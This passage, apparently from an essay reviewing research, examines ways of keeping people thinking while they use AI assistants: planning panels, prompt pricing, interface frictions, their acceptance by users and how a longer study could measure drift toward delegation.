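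Other experiments give some support to working alone first. Su and colleagues cite one in which writers who looked for ideas independently before using a language model came up with more original ones. In another, early access to a model supported critical thinking when people were in a hurry but could impair it when they had enough time. Requiring everyone to start alone may therefore hinder critical thinking when a deadline is close.

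### Planning prompts

People can also think before delegating by stating the purpose of the work. Berry recommends naming one's theoretical framework before asking a model to process anything, but he relies on researchers to remember to do this. Kewenig and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, built such planning into the software. They asked 297 workers to write two briefs with an assistant based on GPT-5.3. One was a proposal on a four-day week for city employees, and the other was advice to a client on hybrid working.

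For the first brief, about half the participants used an interface with planning panels. After they typed a request, a panel prompted them for the message, the reader, what the reader should do, the main objective and the scope. Another panel then offered ways to analyse the problem, structures for the document and points to address. The AI generated these options for each request, and participants could edit them. The other participants had the same chatbot and document editor without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

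| | First brief: panels | First brief: no panels | Second brief: had used panels | Second brief: had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 27.8 min | 16.4 min | 10.8 min | 10.6 min |
| Mental workload (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Remembered the topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

The panels improved the briefs, but human raters saw a larger improvement than a language model did. The model scored all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 and gave those written with the panels 0.09 points more. The human raters read a sample of 107 briefs and gave those written with the panels 0.44 points more, with the largest difference in how feasible the proposals seemed. Presentation may explain part of the higher human figure, because the human raters saw the headings and layout, which the researchers had removed for the model. On the second brief, both the model and the human raters still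 preferred the work of the people who had used the panels.

People who had used the panels also wrote better requests for the second brief. They averaged 14.4 on a 39-point scale of how clearly they stated the goal and divided up the work, compared with 11.1 for the others. Anyone who pasted in the task description scored zero, and 37% of those who had used the panels did this, compared with 44% of the others. Without the pasted requests, the averages are about 22.8 and 19.7. The difference in pasting, which could be chance, therefore accounts for a little under half of the original gap.

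The second brief tests whether people can direct an AI without the panels, but not whether they can write a brief without an AI. The memory test is also weak evidence of understanding. Participants only had to name a brief's topic, and Kewenig and colleagues accepted the other brief's topic too, so someone who remembered only the first brief could score for both. Only 159 of the participants came back for the test, and those with the panels had spent 11 more minutes on the first brief, which could be enough to explain why they remembered it.

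It is also unclear how much of the framing users did themselves, since the AI supplied the options in the panels, as coding agents do when they offer a choice of approaches. One participant said that choosing between goals takes expertise, and people who used the panels felt slightly less in control than those who didn't. However, panel users later wrote more specific requests without a panel's suggestions, so at least some of them had learned what to specify.

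### Putting a price on requests

People may also think more about a request if they have to pay for it. *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (Wang and Lee, 2026) analysed more than 1.8 million prompts from two image generators, Midjourney and BlueWillow. Midjourney had ended its free trial, so people had to pay to use it.

Wang and Lee used difference-in-differences, comparing the change at Midjourney with the change at BlueWillow. Suppose detailed prompts rose from 40% to 50% of all prompts at Midjourney and from 40% to 43% at BlueWillow over the same months. Wang and Lee would attribute 7 of Midjourney's 10 points to the new cost, assuming the other 3 would have happened anyway.

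Someone who wants a picture of a lighthouse can keep generating variants until she likes one, or she can rewrite the request to ask for dusk, a rocky shore and no people. Wang and Lee call the first delegated search and the second human-guided search. When a cost was introduced, people guided more and delegated less, although some kinds of guiding cost more than generating variants. They wrote more precise prompts and put off generating variants until they had narrowed down what they wanted. Wang and Lee conclude that people wanted more control over the result as well as lower costs.

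*Show the cost of each AI prompt*, a summary of the research in the newsletter Science Says, reports a modest change: people spent 5% more time writing prompts and 8% less generating variants of the same image. They also showed more signs of satisfaction, such as enlarging an image. But people who have to pay for another attempt may settle for an image they would previously have rejected, so enlarging it doesn't prove that they liked it more.

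Yao attributes the result to users seeing what their use costs, and the newsletter advises companies to display each employee's consumption. But Midjourney's users faced a new charge, and a display alone might do much less. The charge may also have driven away people who were only playing with the service, which could make the average prompt look more careful even if those who stayed didn't change how they wrote.

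The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* gives cleaner evidence that the price itself can matter. People put six objects in order and could pay to learn the correct place of one of them. The price was randomly set at 0.1 or 0.18 points, worth about 1.5 or 2.7 cents at the bonus rate. Both groups saw a running total of their spending, so only the price differed.

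People with the cheaper help asked for it twice as often (6.7 times versus 3.3), though the difference is only weakly significant. Once the help was gone, all groups were equally accurate, but people who had had the cheaper help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those with the higher-priced help and 92 for those who had never had help. Charging about a cent more per request may therefore have preserved some of the practice people needed to get faster.

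People who worked alone for longer before asking improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this and for initial ability, the number of requests did not predict how much people improved. A price on requests may therefore help mainly by delaying the first one, which a think-first rule does directly. A price also discourages requests that can be useful, such as asking for a second analysis or a list of counter-arguments. At most workplaces the employer pays, so employees have little reason to limit their requests.

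### Effort on the work and effort on the interface

Some obstacles only make an assistant more awkward to use. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with a normal chatbot and with six others that added friction.

| Design | What the user had to do or accept |
|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words, and get a reply about half as long as the request |
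| User Echo | Draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply |
| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time |
| Less is More | Receive one sentence per turn |
| Elenchus | Receive only questions, in the manner of Socrates |

All six methods increased workload, time and people's sense that the text was their own, but only some affected what people remembered. Even holding down four keys with both hands increased the sense of ownership, so ownership is a doubtful sign of thinking. However, holding down the keys also made it impractical to copy the AI's reply, so people had to produce the text some other way.

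In interviews, participants found friction useful when they spent the effort working out what to ask or how to interpret the answer, but obstructive when they spent it managing the interface. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024), an earlier study of learners using AI-written code, similarly recommends having learners work through the problem step by step with the AI before they see the solution. It advises against having them repeatedly trace variables' values or look for errors in deliberately mixed-up code.

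The same obstacle can help one person and hinder another. A 20-word minimum for prompts would make the novice say more than "write a memo on competitors' prices", but it would annoy the expert when she only wants to know how a rival spells a model's name.

### Whether people would put up with it

The main objection to all of these designs is that they take extra time, so people will switch them off or use another tool. The planning panels added 11 minutes to a 16-minute job. Engage-to-Unlock added no time overall, but only because participants then did a related task faster. Someone who writes an essay and moves on to something unrelated would spend five more minutes on the essay without making up the time later.

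Extra steps that keep people thinking also tend to be unpopular. People who used the planning panels wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested designs that interrupt people before they accept an AI's plan for a piece of writing. The design that most reduced over-reliance was not the one participants found most helpful, as Kewenig and colleagues report.

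Engage-to-Unlock is a partial exception. People in that group reported more effort than those who had drafting from the start, but no more frustration or disruption to their writing. *HelpCoach* (2026), a tool that guides learners in asking an AI for help, was also well received. One participant preferred it to an outside chatbot because it offered a middle way between staying stuck and giving up the chance to learn. Participants thought it improved how they managed their own learning, but their questionnaire scores changed no more than a comparison group's, so whether people like a friction doesn't reliably show whether it works.

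These ratings come from people who were paid to take part and had no easy alternative. Su and colleagues blocked copying between their page and other windows to discourage people from using outside chatbots. Chen and Gero had to add a check to stop people from reaching 20 words by repeating a sentence, and they disabled copying from the timed replies. At work, people can usually open a chatbot without any of these obstacles in another browser tab.

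In Kewenig and colleagues' second laboratory task, 40% of participants took the easy route and pasted in the task description as their request, despite a £20 bonus for the best briefs. Outside the laboratory, Claude Code's approval requests added friction, but users could turn them off, and experienced users often did.

An employer could make friction the default instead of relying on volunteers, since product design may affect how much people delegate. But people learn the shortest entry that a mandatory form will accept. After 50 essays, a user of Engage-to-Unlock might type the same sort of sentence each time without thinking.

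Liu and colleagues argue that surface-level changes won't be enough, and that developers should design AI systems to support people's long-term abilities. A tutor that gives hints instead of solutions is a step in that direction, but a worker who needs an answer quickly can switch to an assistant that provides it.

Using friction selectively seems more promising. Su and colleagues suggest varying what an assistant will do according to the user's expertise, the stakes and what the user wants to learn. The planning panels also seem to have had some effect on the next brief, where they added no time. If that effect lasted for ten briefs, a firm could show the panels on every tenth brief, adding an average of about one minute per brief instead of 11. But Kewenig and colleagues tested only the next brief, so the figure of ten is a guess.

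### What would count as slowing drift

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether an intervention slows drift. The essay and puzzle experiments each took about an hour. The planning study took one session, followed by the memory test three days later. Wang and Lee's prompts came from ordinary use, but they don't show what people could do without the AI.

A longer study would also have to distinguish less delegation from slower drift toward it. Suppose a firm randomly gives half of its staff an assistant with a think-first rule and records how often the AI supplies a report's conclusion. The table shows two invented results.

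| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Think-first rule, result A | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Think-first rule, result B | 30% | 32% | +2 points |

In both results, people with the rule delegate less in July than their colleagues. The rule slowed the drift towards delegation only in result B. In result A, it lowered the starting point, and staff then drifted as fast as everyone else. A single-session experiment can measure only the January figures.

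The firm would need to count conclusions that staff reached with other tools, because the rule could appear to work if staff simply delegated their thinking elsewhere. The firm could also keep the sentences people wrote to unlock the drafting mode. If these became shorter and more alike each month, and the finished reports increasingly contradicted them, people would still be writing first but no longer using what they wrote.
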